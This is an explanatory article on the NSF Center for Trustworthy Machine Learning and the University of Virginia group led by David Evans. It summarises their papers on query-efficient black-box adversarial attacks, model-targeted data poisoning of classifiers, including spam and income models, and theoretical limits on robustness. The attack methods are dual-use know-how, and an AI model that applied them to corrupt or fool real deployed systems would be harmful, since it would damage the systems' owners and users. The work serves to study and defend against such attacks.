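# David Evans and the University of Virginia in the NSF Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning

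## What was the Center, and what was Virginia's part in it?

The Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning (CTML) was a joint project of six American universities on the security of machine learning. Its members studied how an adversary can make a trained model fail and what a defender can do about it. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) began funding it in October 2018 under a five-year grant. Patrick McDaniel, a computer scientist then at Pennsylvania State University, directed the Center, and David Evans led the group at the University of Virginia (UVA).

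Evans has taught at Virginia since 1999 and came to machine learning from computer security. His home page, *David Evans*, lists a book on secure multi-party computation (ways for several parties to compute a result together without showing each other their data) alongside his present work on the privacy, security and fairness of AI systems. Before the Center began, he had worked with his doctoral student Weilin Xu and Xu's co-adviser Yanjun Qi on programs that detect malware in PDF files. They took 500 malicious files and deleted, inserted and replaced parts of them at random. They opened each variant in a vulnerable copy of Adobe Reader to check that it still did harm, then made further variants from the ones the detector scored as least malicious. *FOSAD Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Evans (2019), reports that this search got all 500 files past a detector named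 Hidost. After two rounds of retraining, Hidost flagged 53% of the harmless files in one test collection, where the original had flagged none.

### The basic terms

An example from the same lectures illustrates most of the vocabulary. Hannah Chen (later Hannah Cyberey, and one of Evans's doctoral students) gave a classifier a viewer's review from a collection of film reviews. The review opens "Hilarious film, I had a great time watching it", and the classifier rated it positive with 99% confidence. Replacing one word with "movies" lowered the confidence to 91%, and separately replacing another with "researching" lowered it to 92%. With both replacements, the classifier rated the review negative with 73% confidence, though a human reader would still take it for praise.

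The altered review is an *adversarial example*, an input to which someone has deliberately made a small change so that a model misclassifies it. The *perturbation budget*, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, measured by a stated distance. For the review, the distance could be the number of words changed, with a budget of two. Image researchers treat a picture as a list of numbers and use a few standard distances. The L∞ distance between two pictures is the largest change to any single number, L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, and L0 is how many numbers differ.

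Let f be a classifier, x an input, Δ a measure of distance and ε the largest change allowed. An altered input x′ is an adversarial example if f(x′) ≠ f(x) and Δ(x, x′) ≤ ε. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer t needs f(x′) = t. These definitions assume that a change within the limit never alters the correct answer, which is plausible for two words in a long review but much less so for two words in a short one. Evans told students that the standard distances were "useful for theory and experiments, but not realistic". The PDF attack didn't use them and allowed any change that preserved the file's malicious behavior.

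Suppose the classifier gets 50 of 1,000 reviews wrong. Its *risk*, the share of ordinary inputs it gets wrong, is 5%. If some two-word swap would make it misclassify another 300 reviews, its *adversarial risk*, the share of inputs for which some change within the budget leads to a misclassified input, is 35%. Experimenters usually can't try every possible swap, so they report a weaker measure, *robust accuracy*, which is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the attacks they tried. If their attack finds a damaging swap for only 200 of those 300 reviews, they will report a robust accuracy of 75%, when a perfect attack would have left 65%. Weak attacks make a model look safer than it is, which is a large part of why research on defenses has been so hard to judge.

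In a *poisoning attack*, the adversary acts earlier and corrupts the model by controlling a small part of its training data. A film studio might plant a few hundred unusual reviews where it knows the developers will collect them. In a profile of Evans's group, the University of Virginia gives the example of a spammer who corrupts a spam filter's training so that the filter lets the spammer's messages through.

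### Money and members

The grant came from the National Science Foundation's Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC) program, which reserves its largest project class, "Frontier", for budgets of $5 million to $10 million over up to five years. The Center was at the top of that range. Penn State announced a grant of $9.98 million over five years, which the National Science Foundation rounded to $10 million in *NSF announces $78.2 million to support frontiers of cybersecurity, privacy research*. It was the largest grant in a batch of more than 225 new projects.

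Besides McDaniel and Evans, the founding members were Dan Boneh and Percy Liang of Stanford, Kamalika Chaudhuri of the University of California, San Diego, Somesh Jha of the University of Wisconsin and Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley. They came from security, statistics and machine-learning theory, and McDaniel presented that mix as the point of the Center. UC San Diego's *$10M Grant from NSF Establishes Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning* gives the number of universities as seven but names only six, the same six that NSF listed, so seven is probably an error. The membership had changed slightly by June 2022, when a poster by McDaniel, Hasan and colleagues (2022), *The Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, listed Jacob Steinhardt for Berkeley instead of Song.

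NSF funded the universities through separate awards under one title, and Virginia's is number 1804603. How the money was divided is less clear. Penn State's *SaTC*, the university's record of its own award, lists $4,971,520, but McDaniel's curriculum vitae, *Patrick Drew McDaniel*, lists $2,044,550 for Penn State and $9,649,366 for the whole project. CPS-VO's *SaTC*, the entry for Virginia's award on a public site for such research projects, gives dates and a full abstract but no amount. Virginia's share cannot be calculated by subtraction either, because the two figures for Penn State differ by a factor of more than two.

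### The research agenda

The award abstract divides the work by when an adversary attacks. The investigators called the first direction "inference attacks". Inference here means the stage at which a finished model gives its answers, so this direction covers adversarial examples. They aimed to develop "formally grounded" measurements of robustness and to understand the limits and costs of attacks. A measurement backed by a proof avoids the weakness of robust accuracy, which depends on how clever the tester's attack is. Most of Virginia's Center papers belong to this direction, including work on attacks that need few queries to a model, on whether adversarial examples are unavoidable, and on which errors a defense should prevent first.

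The second direction was attacks on training. The investigators wanted to develop rigorous measures of how well a learner withstands corrupted data, and new training methods that resist manipulation. Virginia's papers on poisoning belong to this direction.

The third, "abuses of ML", was a looser collection. It covered the misuse of generative models to produce fake content and the theft of models, in which an adversary who can only query a model uses its answers to build a copy. These problems have little in common technically. Producing fake content involves using a model that works as intended to do harm, while model theft harms the model's owner.

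The list does not include privacy, which much of Evans's group worked on. They studied what an outsider can learn about a model's training data by examining the model. For example, the doctoral students Bargav Jayaraman and Anshuman Suri and the undergraduate Katherine Knipmeyer studied whether an attacker can tell that a particular person's record was in the data. The omission is easy to overlook because researchers also call these attacks "inference attacks," since the attacker infers something, but the award abstract uses the phrase to mean something else.

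A result on the 2022 poster shows what the other universities did with the agenda. Many attacks treat the features of an input as numbers that an adversary can change freely, but in some domains the features depend on one another. A network connection that uses the UDP protocol, for instance, cannot carry the control flags of TCP, so an input that combines them describes traffic that could not exist. McDaniel and colleagues reported that up to 80% of the adversarial examples from leading attacks broke the rules of their domain, and that enforcing those rules restored up to 34% of the model's accuracy. Both figures are maximums, but they mean that some of the weakness researchers had measured in such models came from attacks nobody could carry out. Evans made the same complaint about simple distances.

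### What Virginia did

Virginia's researchers were mostly students. The University of Virginia's *Graduated PhD Students* shows that some dissertations from those years closely track the Center's agenda. Xiao Zhang, who arrived in the summer of 2018, wrote on intrinsic robustness, the highest robustness that any classifier in a given family can reach on a task. Fnu Suya, whom Yuan Tian co-advised, wrote on the limits of data poisoning. Evans's department colleague Mohammad Mahmoody and Mahmoody's collaborator Saeed Mahloujifar, who earned his doctorate at Virginia, joined them in the theoretical work.

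The group had an unusually large number of undergraduates. The 2022 poster lists eight undergraduate researchers at Virginia, five at Penn State and one under San Diego and Stanford. In the summer of 2020, Emily Buerk, Jessie Li, Konrad Siebor and Brian Tran worked on black-box attacks, in which the attacker can query a model but cannot see its parameters. A high-school student, William Buerk, started working on the same subject that autumn.

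Evans also taught the field to outsiders while it was still taking shape. In August 2019 he gave a three-day mini-course on trustworthy machine learning at the International School on Foundations of Security Analysis and Design in Bertinoro, Italy. The first day covered the basics of machine learning as well as attacks, the second covered defenses, and the third covered privacy, fairness and abuse. He started from what he called the paradox of "trustworthy" machine learning: if people could specify precisely what a model should do, they would not need machine learning to do it. On this view, the best one can hope for is to verify certain properties of a model, such as robustness to small changes. That aim is modest compared with the Center's public language about a new science of safe machine learning, and it describes fairly well what his group went on to produce.

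The Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning's *Outreach & Education* page lists three courses at Virginia: one on the security and privacy of machine learning, one on everyday ethics for computer scientists, and a seminar on how artificial intelligence will change humanity. With the Bertinoro course, Virginia has four of the page's eight entries. Berkeley has three, and the other is a webinar on YouTube.

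### Outreach, promised and delivered

In the NSF award abstract, the investigators also promised a massive open online course on trustworthy machine learning, an annual conference, a joint summer school aimed at underrepresented groups, and webinars for high-school students.

The webinar exists, and the poster lists work with schools: a week of training for middle- and high-school teachers in 2019, sessions with Girls Who Code in 2021 and 2022, a program for high-school students in San Francisco, and summer camps. Members also contributed to policy documents on AI and cybersecurity in 2020 and 2021. A project slide from the Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning gives totals of more than 50 publications and 65 keynotes and distinguished lectures.

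The Center's larger promises, an open online course, a conference and a summer school, are harder to match with events. Neither the outreach page nor the poster lists an open online course on the subject. Evans would have been an obvious person to build one, since his Udacity courses on introductory programming and cryptography have enrolled over 500,000 and over 70,000 people. The nearest candidate for the conference is the 2023 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning, which the poster includes among the Center's educational efforts, but it is a professional society's meeting and came in the Center's fifth year. The outreach page describes the summer school for graduate students and researchers as a plan, with a format and a model to copy, but gives no dates. The Center did not run the summer school at Bertinoro.

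### After 2022

McDaniel left Penn State for the University of Wisconsin–Madison in August 2022. The university's *Professor Patrick McDaniel Takes CDIS to New Heights* introduced him as the Center's director and noted that he had brought research assistants with him. Virginia's award kept its original end date of September 30, 2023, and Penn State's award ended a month later, according to its record.

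HigherGov's *Satc*, an entry in a database of government grants, lists an award to Wisconsin with the same title and abstract as the Center's original grant. The award is worth $3,366,846 and started in October 2022, and its end date has moved from September 2024 to September 2026. The timing suggests that the original grant, or what remained of it, followed the Center's director to Wisconsin. If so, the Wisconsin sum should not be added to the original $9.98 million. The University of Virginia group's website still says the group is a member of the Center, but it now names Wisconsin as the lead and omits Penn State. The University of Virginia's *Active Research Projects*, where Evans dates the project 2018–2023, is a better guide to Virginia's own funding. In 2023 his group also joined ACTION, another multi-university NSF institute, which works on AI agents for cyber defense.

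### Which papers count

A paper is Center work only if it acknowledges the Center or award 1804603. Membership of Evans's group and a date between 2018 and 2023 are not enough, because the group had several grants and published many papers. NSF's public repository helps with checking, since it links papers such as *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* to Virginia's award number. The PDF malware attack fits the Center's theme but is not Center work, because it came before the grant.

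An acknowledgement shows who funded a paper, but very little else. Authors often thank several funders for one paper, and some of the work might have gone ahead without the Center's funding. A shared grant also doesn't show who had which idea. Evans held Virginia's award and his name is on the papers, but students are usually the first authors, and Mahmoody and Mahloujifar brought their own expertise to the theoretical papers.

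## How cheaply can an attacker fool or corrupt a model?

By the time the Center began, researchers knew that they could fool almost any image classifier that had no defenses. Defenders therefore learn little from knowing that an attack is possible. An attack that takes 50,000 queries and one that takes 20 are both possible, but a company can stop the first by limiting how many queries each customer may send. The Center's investigators had promised to study the resources attacks require as well as their limits, and four Virginia papers address those resources. Fnu Suya is the first author of all four, Evans and Yuan Tian are co-authors, and each paper acknowledges award 1804603. Two are about fooling a finished model, where the attacker's effort is measured in queries, and two are about corrupting a model during training, where it is measured in planted examples.

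### Combining two older attacks

In *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019), Suya, Chi and colleagues studied black-box attacks, in which the attacker can only query the model. Each query takes time, may cost money and may expose the attacker. They therefore measured attacks by the average number of queries per adversarial example found, including queries from failed attempts.

Earlier attackers had two strategies. In one, called a transfer attack, the attacker makes adversarial examples against a local model that does the same job as the target and whose parameters are all visible, then tries them on the target. Each attempt takes one query, but most attempts fail if the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, examples made with a single local model worked at most 0.2% of the time. Using several local models at once raised the rate to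 3.4%.

The other strategy is to search. The attacker sends slightly different versions of a picture, watches how the target's confidence scores change, and uses the changes to estimate how to alter the picture next. Such searches usually succeed, but they can take a very large number of queries. An early one averaged over two million per ImageNet picture.

Suya, Jianfeng Chi, Evans and Tian had three ideas for combining the strategies. The first was that a failed transfer is still a good place to start a search, because it probably lies closer to the wrong answer than the original picture does. Their experiments supported this. With a search method named AutoZOOM, the average number of queries fell from 1,610 to 282 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and from 1,203 to 276 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color pictures in ten classes. The paper's headline figure, a reduction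 of over 75%, comes from these results. With a second method, NES, the reduction was about 69% on both collections. Some of the reduction comes from transfers that work at once, but AutoZOOM also needed fewer queries on the MNIST pictures where transfer failed, 770 instead of 3,248.

The savings in queries were smaller on ImageNet, at 32% with AutoZOOM and 23% with NES. The hybrid attack succeeded on 98% to 100% of the pictures there, compared with 3.4% for transfer alone and 95% to 100% for searching alone, so adding transfer to the search mostly reduced the number of queries needed.

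Their second idea was to retrain the local models on the target's outputs from a search, so that later transfers would work more often. On MNIST this further reduced the number of queries AutoZOOM needed, from 282 to 194. On CIFAR-10 the transfer rate fell from 66% to 20%, and the number of queries rose from 276 to 459. The authors suspected that the pictures produced by a search are too similar to be good training data. They did not try retraining on ImageNet because it required too much computation.

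Suya and colleagues found no support for the third idea, that local models could guide the search. The changes that most affected a local model were almost unrelated to those that most affected the target. They left the question open because other researchers had made some use of local models in this way for attacks in which any wrong answer counted as success.

The hybrid attack also worked much less well against robust models, which developers train on adversarial examples to resist attacks. On CIFAR-10 it reduced the number of queries by less than 4%. The reduction rose to 21% with AutoZOOM and 32% with NES when the local models were robust too, but those local models worked poorly against ordinary targets. The team tried all 31 combinations of five local models and found none that worked well against both robust and ordinary targets. An attacker would therefore need additional queries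 to find out which kind the target was.

Robust training looks more effective when measured by the number of queries an attacker needs than by the number of attacks that succeed. On MNIST, AutoZOOM alone needed about 50,000 queries per success against the robust model, roughly 30 times as many as against the ordinary one, even though its goal was easier against the robust model, where any wrong answer counted as a success.

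### Starting with the easy pictures

The number of queries an attack needs varies greatly from picture to picture, so an attacker who needs only a few adversarial examples, and does not care which, can go for the easy ones. Suya and colleagues found that when an attack quickly fools the local models on a picture, fooling the target on that picture also tends to take few queries. Their attacker tries a transfer on every picture, starting with the most promising, before beginning to search. To get 10 successes from 100 ImageNet pictures, this attacker needed about 79,000 queries, 72% fewer than one who took the pictures in random order.

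On the robust CIFAR-10 model, ten successes from 1,000 pictures took about 20 queries when the pictures were ranked, against 24,000 in random order. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the random attacker finishes a long search on each picture before moving to the next. Another experiment in the paper shows that an attacker who tried one transfer per picture, in random order, would have had ten successes after about 100 queries. Most of the saving therefore comes from trying the transfer attack on every picture first, and the ranking only reduces 100 queries to 20. Still, ten errors in 20 queries is a poor result for a model built to resist attack. Robust accuracy would not reveal this weakness, because it doesn't measure how few queries an attacker needs for the weakest pictures.

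### Steering a model with planted data

In *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, Suya, Saeed Mahloujifar, Anshuman Suri, Evans and Tian divided a poisoning attack into two steps. The attacker first chooses a target model that makes the desired errors, then looks for training examples that will lead the developer to train that model. The same method can therefore be used for many purposes, from lowering overall accuracy to causing errors for a single group of people.

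Their proof covers convex models, including two common linear classifiers, the support vector machine (SVM) and logistic regression. Training looks for the parameters with the lowest loss, which measures how badly the model fits the data. A convex model's loss is shaped like a single bowl. With the usual penalty on large parameters, training on the same data always produces the same parameters, so an attacker who knows the data can work out how an extra example will change them.

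The attacker adds examples one at a time. Each new example is the one on which the current model's loss exceeds the target model's loss by the most. Retraining reduces the total loss, so it pulls the model toward the target where the two disagree most. The size of that largest disagreement also serves as the measure of distance:

D(θ, θₚ) = max over (x, y) of [ℓ(θ; x, y) − ℓ(θₚ; x, y)]

Here θ is the current model, θₚ the target model and ℓ the loss on an input x with label y. If D is close to zero, the current model fits every possible example almost as well as the target does. The authors proved that within T added examples the attack produces a model whose distance from the target is at most

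[α(T) + L(θₚ) − L(θ꜀)] / (γT)

where L is the total loss on the clean data, θ꜀ is the model trained on clean data alone, γ is a constant for the task and target, and α(T) grows only as fast as the logarithm of T. The abstract gives a weaker rate, in which the distance shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so that four times as many would halve it. Under the theorem, going from 1,000 examples to 4,000 reduces the guaranteed distance to about 30% of what it was, or less.

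The formula also implies that an attacker needs fewer added examples to reach a target model that fits the clean data well. The team checked this on the digits 1 and 7 from MNIST, with two target models that both had error rates of about 15%. Approaching the one with the higher loss on clean data took 6,762 added examples and approaching the other took 3,206, so an attacker can roughly halve the number needed by choosing the target carefully.

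They also proved a minimum number of examples the attacker must add. With fewer, some other model will fit the combined data better than the target model does, and training will produce that model instead. Comparing this minimum with the number the attack used shows how many fewer examples a better attack could use.

The team tested its attack on Adult, a dataset for predicting whether a person has a high or low income. They picked groups of low-income people whom the clean model classified perfectly and tried to make the model classify them as high-income. For one group, adding 1,866 examples to a training set of 15,682 was enough to reduce an SVM's accuracy on that group from 100% to 0.5%. No attack could have produced the same model with fewer than about 1,667 added examples. The best earlier attack of this kind, the KKT attack, left accuracy at 15% with the same number of examples as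 the new attack. Against logistic regression, the KKT attack hardly worked. It left accuracy on another group at 96%, while the new attack again reduced it to 0.5%.

Lowering a model's overall accuracy could take far more added examples. To lower an SVM's accuracy on the digits 1 and 7 from 99% to 86%, the attack added 6,192 examples to 13,007 genuine ones, and the KKT attack did slightly better with the same number. Few attackers control that much of a model's training data. But on Dogfish, a set of 1,800 training pictures of dogs and fish, 32 added examples were enough to reduce accuracy from 98.5% to 90%.

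All these results assume an attacker who knows the training data and process, can add any example with any label, and faces no defense. These assumptions suit a study of the worst case, but they make the figures a poor predictor of how much effort a real attack would take.

The proof does not extend to deep neural networks, because their loss is not convex. Training one twice on the same data can give different models, depending on the random starting parameters and the order of the examples. At first, the attack failed on a small network, lowering accuracy on the targeted digit by less than 2% even when the researchers added more than half as many examples as the clean data contained. It worked after they removed most of the randomness from training and restricted the attacker to real pictures with wrong labels. When the attacker did not know the network's starting parameters, the results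 varied widely but were still better than those from mislabeling pictures at random. The attack remained unstable on convolutional networks, the usual kind for images at the time.

### Why some data resist poisoning

The difference between the digits and Dogfish led Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) to write *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* They ran four leading attacks on linear models, each time adding examples equal to 3% of the clean training set. The attacks did about equally well on any one dataset, but the damage differed greatly between datasets. The table gives the results of the best attack on an SVM.

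| Dataset | Error before attack (%) | Increase in error (percentage points) | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ attacker's room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1 and 7 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6 and 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5 | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4 and 9 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron email | 2.9 | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

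The last two columns give the authors' explanation. Separation is the distance between the two classes in the direction the clean model uses to tell them apart, and spread is how much the examples within a class vary in that direction. The attacker's room is the range, in the same direction, in which planted examples may lie. Data resist poisoning when the classes are compact and far apart and the attacker has little room. The authors worked out the best attack exactly for a simple case with one feature and two bell-shaped classes. For linear models in general, they proved only an upper limit on the damage. This limit rises with the clean model's loss, the share of planted examples and the attacker's room.

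A low error rate before the attack does not protect a model from poisoning. When the team removed the borderline emails from the Enron dataset, the initial error fell to 0.2%, but poisoning still raised it by 33 percentage points. Enron, the most vulnerable dataset, is used for spam filtering, where attackers have an obvious motive to plant bad examples.

The authors note that they have shown a correlation, not a cause. Their explanation still suggests defenses, and they began testing two. Filtering out extreme examples, which limits the attacker's options, kept the error after poisoning on Enron to 28.8% instead of 34.8%, a modest gain. Better features helped more consistently. In a test with pictures of trucks and ships, the damage fell steadily as the network that supplied the features improved.

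"Resistant" here refers only to overall error. Adult is among the most resistant datasets in the table, but the earlier attack cut a group's accuracy on it from 100% to almost zero, though with about four times the share of planted examples. A developer who watched only the overall error rate could miss such a drop.

### Attacks on privacy

*Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020), the main example of the group's privacy research, is about detecting whether a record was in the training data. It acknowledges two other NSF grants, so the Center's award does not seem to have funded it.

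### Are such attacks realistic?

The attackers in these papers may have more information and resources than any real attacker would. The hybrid attack, for instance, requires the target's confidence score for every possible answer and ready-made local models for the same task. Members of the group examined this problem in *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), which reviewed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and sorted them by what the attacker can ask, what the target returns, and how much relevant data the attacker has.

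Their review supports much of the objection. Commercial services often return scores for only the few likeliest answers, yet just one of the 164 attacks was designed for that situation. They found none designed for an attacker who has plenty of data that only partly resembles the target's, which is probably the usual case for someone collecting pictures from the internet. When the target returned only its top answer, the best attack succeeded 20% of the time within 10,000 queries, while attacks with access to every score succeeded almost always. The low query counts in the hybrid paper therefore apply to an unusually well-informed attacker.

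In other respects, researchers had underestimated attackers. Developers of transfer attacks usually compare them after a fixed number of steps on the local model, often 10 or 40, although a real attacker has no reason to stop there. When run for longer, one attack's success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80%, and it still took less time than a rival attack needed for 40 steps. The paper recommends giving every attack the same amount of time. It adds that an attacker cannot easily tell when to stop, because the success rate against the local models reaches 100% almost at once and reveals little about the target.

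Researchers had also compared new attacks with older ones that had less information. One team had reported an attack that used local models and needed 1,242 queries on average, while an older attack without them needed 2,317. Suya and colleagues gave the older attack the same local models, using them much as in the hybrid attack of 2019, and it then needed 117 queries.

The authors concede that classifying everyday images is not a security-critical task. Some researchers say attacks developed on images will carry over to malware detectors, but the review found little evidence that results on images are a good guide to which attack to adapt.

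## Are adversarial examples unavoidable?

The attacks in these papers succeeded, with some difficulty, even against models that developers had trained to resist them. By 2018 several theorists had proposed an explanation that would apply to any model, however it was trained. They argued that in spaces with very many dimensions, almost every input may lie close to one that the model gets wrong. If that is why image classifiers are vulnerable, work on better defenses cannot achieve much. Three Virginia papers, all of which credit the Center's award, examined whether the argument applies to real images.

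### The impossibility theorem

Justin Gilmer and colleagues proved a version of the result for data spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended it to any distribution with concentration of measure, meaning that every set of non-negligible probability lies close to almost all points. The paper lists other funders, so it is not Center work.

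Let c(x) be the correct label of an input x, and let f be a classifier. The error region E is the set of inputs for which f(x) ≠ c(x). If inputs follow a probability distribution μ, the risk of f is μ(E), the probability that an input falls in E. An attacker with budget ε succeeds whenever x lies within ε of the error region, because a permitted change can then move x into it. The set of all such inputs, including E itself, is the ε-expansion of E:

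E_ε = {x : Δ(x, x′) ≤ ε for some x′ in E}

Adversarial risk is the probability of this larger set:

AdvRisk_ε(f) = μ(E_ε) = Pr[f(x′) ≠ c(x′) for some x′ with Δ(x, x′) ≤ ε]

Here the model's answer must match the correct label of the altered input, rather than the model's answer to the original input. If the model gets the original input right and small changes never alter the correct label, the two tests agree.

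The concentration function h gives the smallest expansion that any region of a given size can have:

h(α, ε) = inf {μ(E_ε) : μ(E) ≥ α}

A classifier with risk α has an error region of probability α. That region is one of the sets over which h takes the minimum, so the classifier's adversarial risk is at least h(α, ε). The proof does not depend on how the classifier works or was trained. The bound is also exact, because a classifier that is wrong only on the region that expands least attains it. The intrinsic robustness of all classifiers with risk at least α is therefore 1 − h(α, ε).

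For data that follow a standard Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in every direction), mathematicians have known h since the 1970s. With straight-line distance, the region that expands least is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Expanding it by ε just moves the boundary by ε, so

h(α, ε) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε)

where Φ(t) is the share of a one-dimensional bell curve that lies below t. A half-space containing 5% of the data has its boundary 1.645 standard deviations from the center. A budget of 1 moves the boundary to 0.645, and the region then contains about 26% of the data. A budget of 3 raises this to 91%.

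A change of this size is relatively small when the input has many dimensions. In 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in an MNIST digit, a typical point lies about 28 units from the center, so a change of 3 is about a tenth of that distance. The typical distance grows with the square root of the number of dimensions, but the formula for h stays the same. With enough dimensions, a relatively tiny change can therefore move almost any input into the error region.

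Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody showed that many other textbook distributions behave this way. They did not know whether photographs do, and suggested the question for future work.

### Measuring real pictures

Mahloujifar, Xiao Zhang, Mahmoody and Evans took up that question in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019). Because nobody has a formula for the distribution of photographs or can check every possible region, they estimated probabilities by counting pictures in a dataset and considered only regions with simple shapes. For the L∞ distance, they covered the data with boxes (hyperrectangles) and treated everything outside them as the error region. For straight-line distance, they built the error region from balls.

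The simple shapes prevent a form of overfitting. A very flexible region can fit closely around the pictures in a sample and seem to expand slowly, then do much worse on new pictures. The team saw this with regions defined by neural networks. For boxes and balls, they proved that the estimate converges to the true value of h if the numbers of shapes and pictures grow together at suitable rates. The theorem requires finding the best region at each stage, which their search method could not guarantee. The method grouped the most tightly packed pictures into clusters and drew boxes around them, so that the errors would lie far from most of the data.

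On CIFAR-10 they allowed each color value to change by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255 (8/255). They compared their region with a well-known robust classifier by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, which got 12.70% of ordinary pictures wrong. The best region containing at least that share of pictures had an adversarial risk of 29.21%, while Madry's classifier had 52.96%. On MNIST the figures were much closer, 8.28% and 10.70%.

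Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that concentration could not be the only cause of the weakness on CIFAR-10, and that Madry's MNIST classifier was already close to the limit. The first conclusion is much safer, because finding a region that expands slowly proves, apart from sampling error, that h is no larger than the figure found. The second depends on there being no much better region, and failing to find one is weak evidence of that because a better search might succeed.

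### A better search

A better search succeeded two years later, when Jack Prescott, then an undergraduate, worked with Zhang and Evans to replace the boxes with half-spaces. Their paper, *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021), extended the Gaussian formula to bell curves that are wider in some directions than in others, and to other distances, including L∞. The extended formula gives a lower bound on h, and in several special cases a half-space reaches it exactly.

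Half-spaces are also practical because a short formula gives the distance from any picture to the boundary, and expanding a half-space produces another half-space. They have few parameters to fit, so the method needs fewer pictures. The team looked for directions in which the data vary widely, so that few pictures would lie just beyond the boundary. They placed the boundary so that the required share of pictures fell on the wrong side.

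The table compares the adversarial risk of the best regions found by the two methods, using L∞ distance. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 in the image datasets.

| Data | Budget | Minimum ordinary error (%) | Adversarial risk, boxes (%) | Adversarial risk, half-spaces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Gaussian data | 1 | 5 | 89.75 | 26.37 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1 | 7.24 | 1.75 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.3 | 5 | 17.46 | 8.01 |
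| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5 | 18.13 | 6.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5 | 28.83 | 7.34 |

The Gaussian row is the best test of the methods because its true answer is known to be 25.95%. Half-spaces came very close, and the boxes missed by more than 60 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, a classifier with an ordinary error of about 5% could in principle have an adversarial risk of only 6.28%, so concentration explains very little of the weakness of real models. The MNIST row also undermines the earlier conclusion about Madry's classifier, which seemed close to the limit only because the older search was poor.

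The University of Virginia's 2021 profile of the group was more hopeful than the papers justify. It reported that earlier impossibility results "may be overcome" and that the team had relaxed the assumptions behind them. The theorem still holds, but the researchers measured concentration, the quantity on which it depends, and found it too small to matter much for these pictures. Zhang described the algorithm as a possible building block for better defenses, although it measures concentration and the work produced no robust model. The results do support the article's practical message that stronger defenses are still worth pursuing.

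### Adding the labels

The half-space result left a large gap between the robustness that seemed possible and what anyone had achieved. Zhang and Evans (2021) argued in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* that part of this gap came from how they had measured the limit. The concentration function h depends only on the inputs, so randomly reassigning every label in CIFAR-10 would not change it, even though the task would become meaningless.

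Zhang and Evans illustrated the problem with two Gaussian clusters of equal size, one for each class. The correct label depends on which side of the midpoint an input lies on. They proved that the region that expands least is a half-space at the end of one cluster farthest from the other class. The "optimal" classifier therefore gets the most obvious cases wrong while getting the borderline ones right. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a classifier, so its robustness is a poor guide to what training can achieve.

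To exclude such cases, they required the errors to fall on inputs whose labels are open to doubt. Let η(x)_y be the share of people who give input x the label y. The label uncertainty of x is

1 − η(x)_c(x) + max η(x)_y, taken over all labels y other than c(x)

If 90% of people choose the assigned label "cat" and the rest choose "dog", the score is 1 − 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.2. An even split gives 1, and if everyone chooses "dog" the score is 2, which suggests that the assigned label is wrong. The uncertainty of a region is the average score of the inputs in it.

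The uncertainty scores came from CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which many people labeled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures. The average score was below 0.1 for all the pictures, but between 0.17 and 0.23 for those that leading robust models got wrong. Zhang and Evans therefore searched for the least expanding region with an average uncertainty of at least 0.17.

For classifiers with an ordinary error of at least 8%, the condition lowered the estimated limit on robustness from about 90% to 82%. The best model at the time had an ordinary error of about 8% and a robust accuracy of 66%. Of the 34 percentage points it lost, ordinary errors account for 8, concentration for about 2 and uncertain labels for about 8, which leaves 16 unexplained.

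The labels had a much smaller effect at an ordinary error of 5%. The condition lowered the estimate only from 92.4% to 91.0%, and estimates varied by about a point between runs. The claim that uncertain inputs explain more of the weakness than concentration therefore depends heavily on the assumed error rate.

### How firm is the limit?

None of these estimates comes with a usable classifier. The classifier in the argument is right everywhere outside a chosen region, so whoever builds it must already know the right answers. They could then give the right answers inside the region too, and adversarial risk would be zero. The definition of intrinsic robustness therefore has to assume some minimum error. Defenders need to know what a training method can learn from a limited number of examples, a question Prescott and colleagues explicitly left aside. Other theorists have shown that robust training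 can require far more examples or more computation than ordinary training, as *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) recounts. Either could account for some of the missing points.

The search may also have missed better regions. With the label condition, Zhang and Evans went back to combining boxes or balls, adding them one at a time. Without the condition, this search did almost as well on CIFAR-10 as half-spaces, giving a limit of 92.4% compared with 93.7% at 5% error. That result is somewhat reassuring, but there is no similar check on the search with the condition. A better region would raise the limit, so 82% is an estimate and hasn't been proven to be the maximum.

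The argument may also be circular, because the threshold of 0.17 came from the errors of existing models, and the limit covers only classifiers whose errors are at least that uncertain. This may matter less than it seems, because Zhang and Evans found that the uncertainty of a model's errors rose as the model became more accurate, so better models will probably still meet the condition. The method is hard to extend to other datasets because few have labels from many people. Zhang and Evans tried using a model's own predictions to find doubtful labels, but the results matched human disagreement only weakly.

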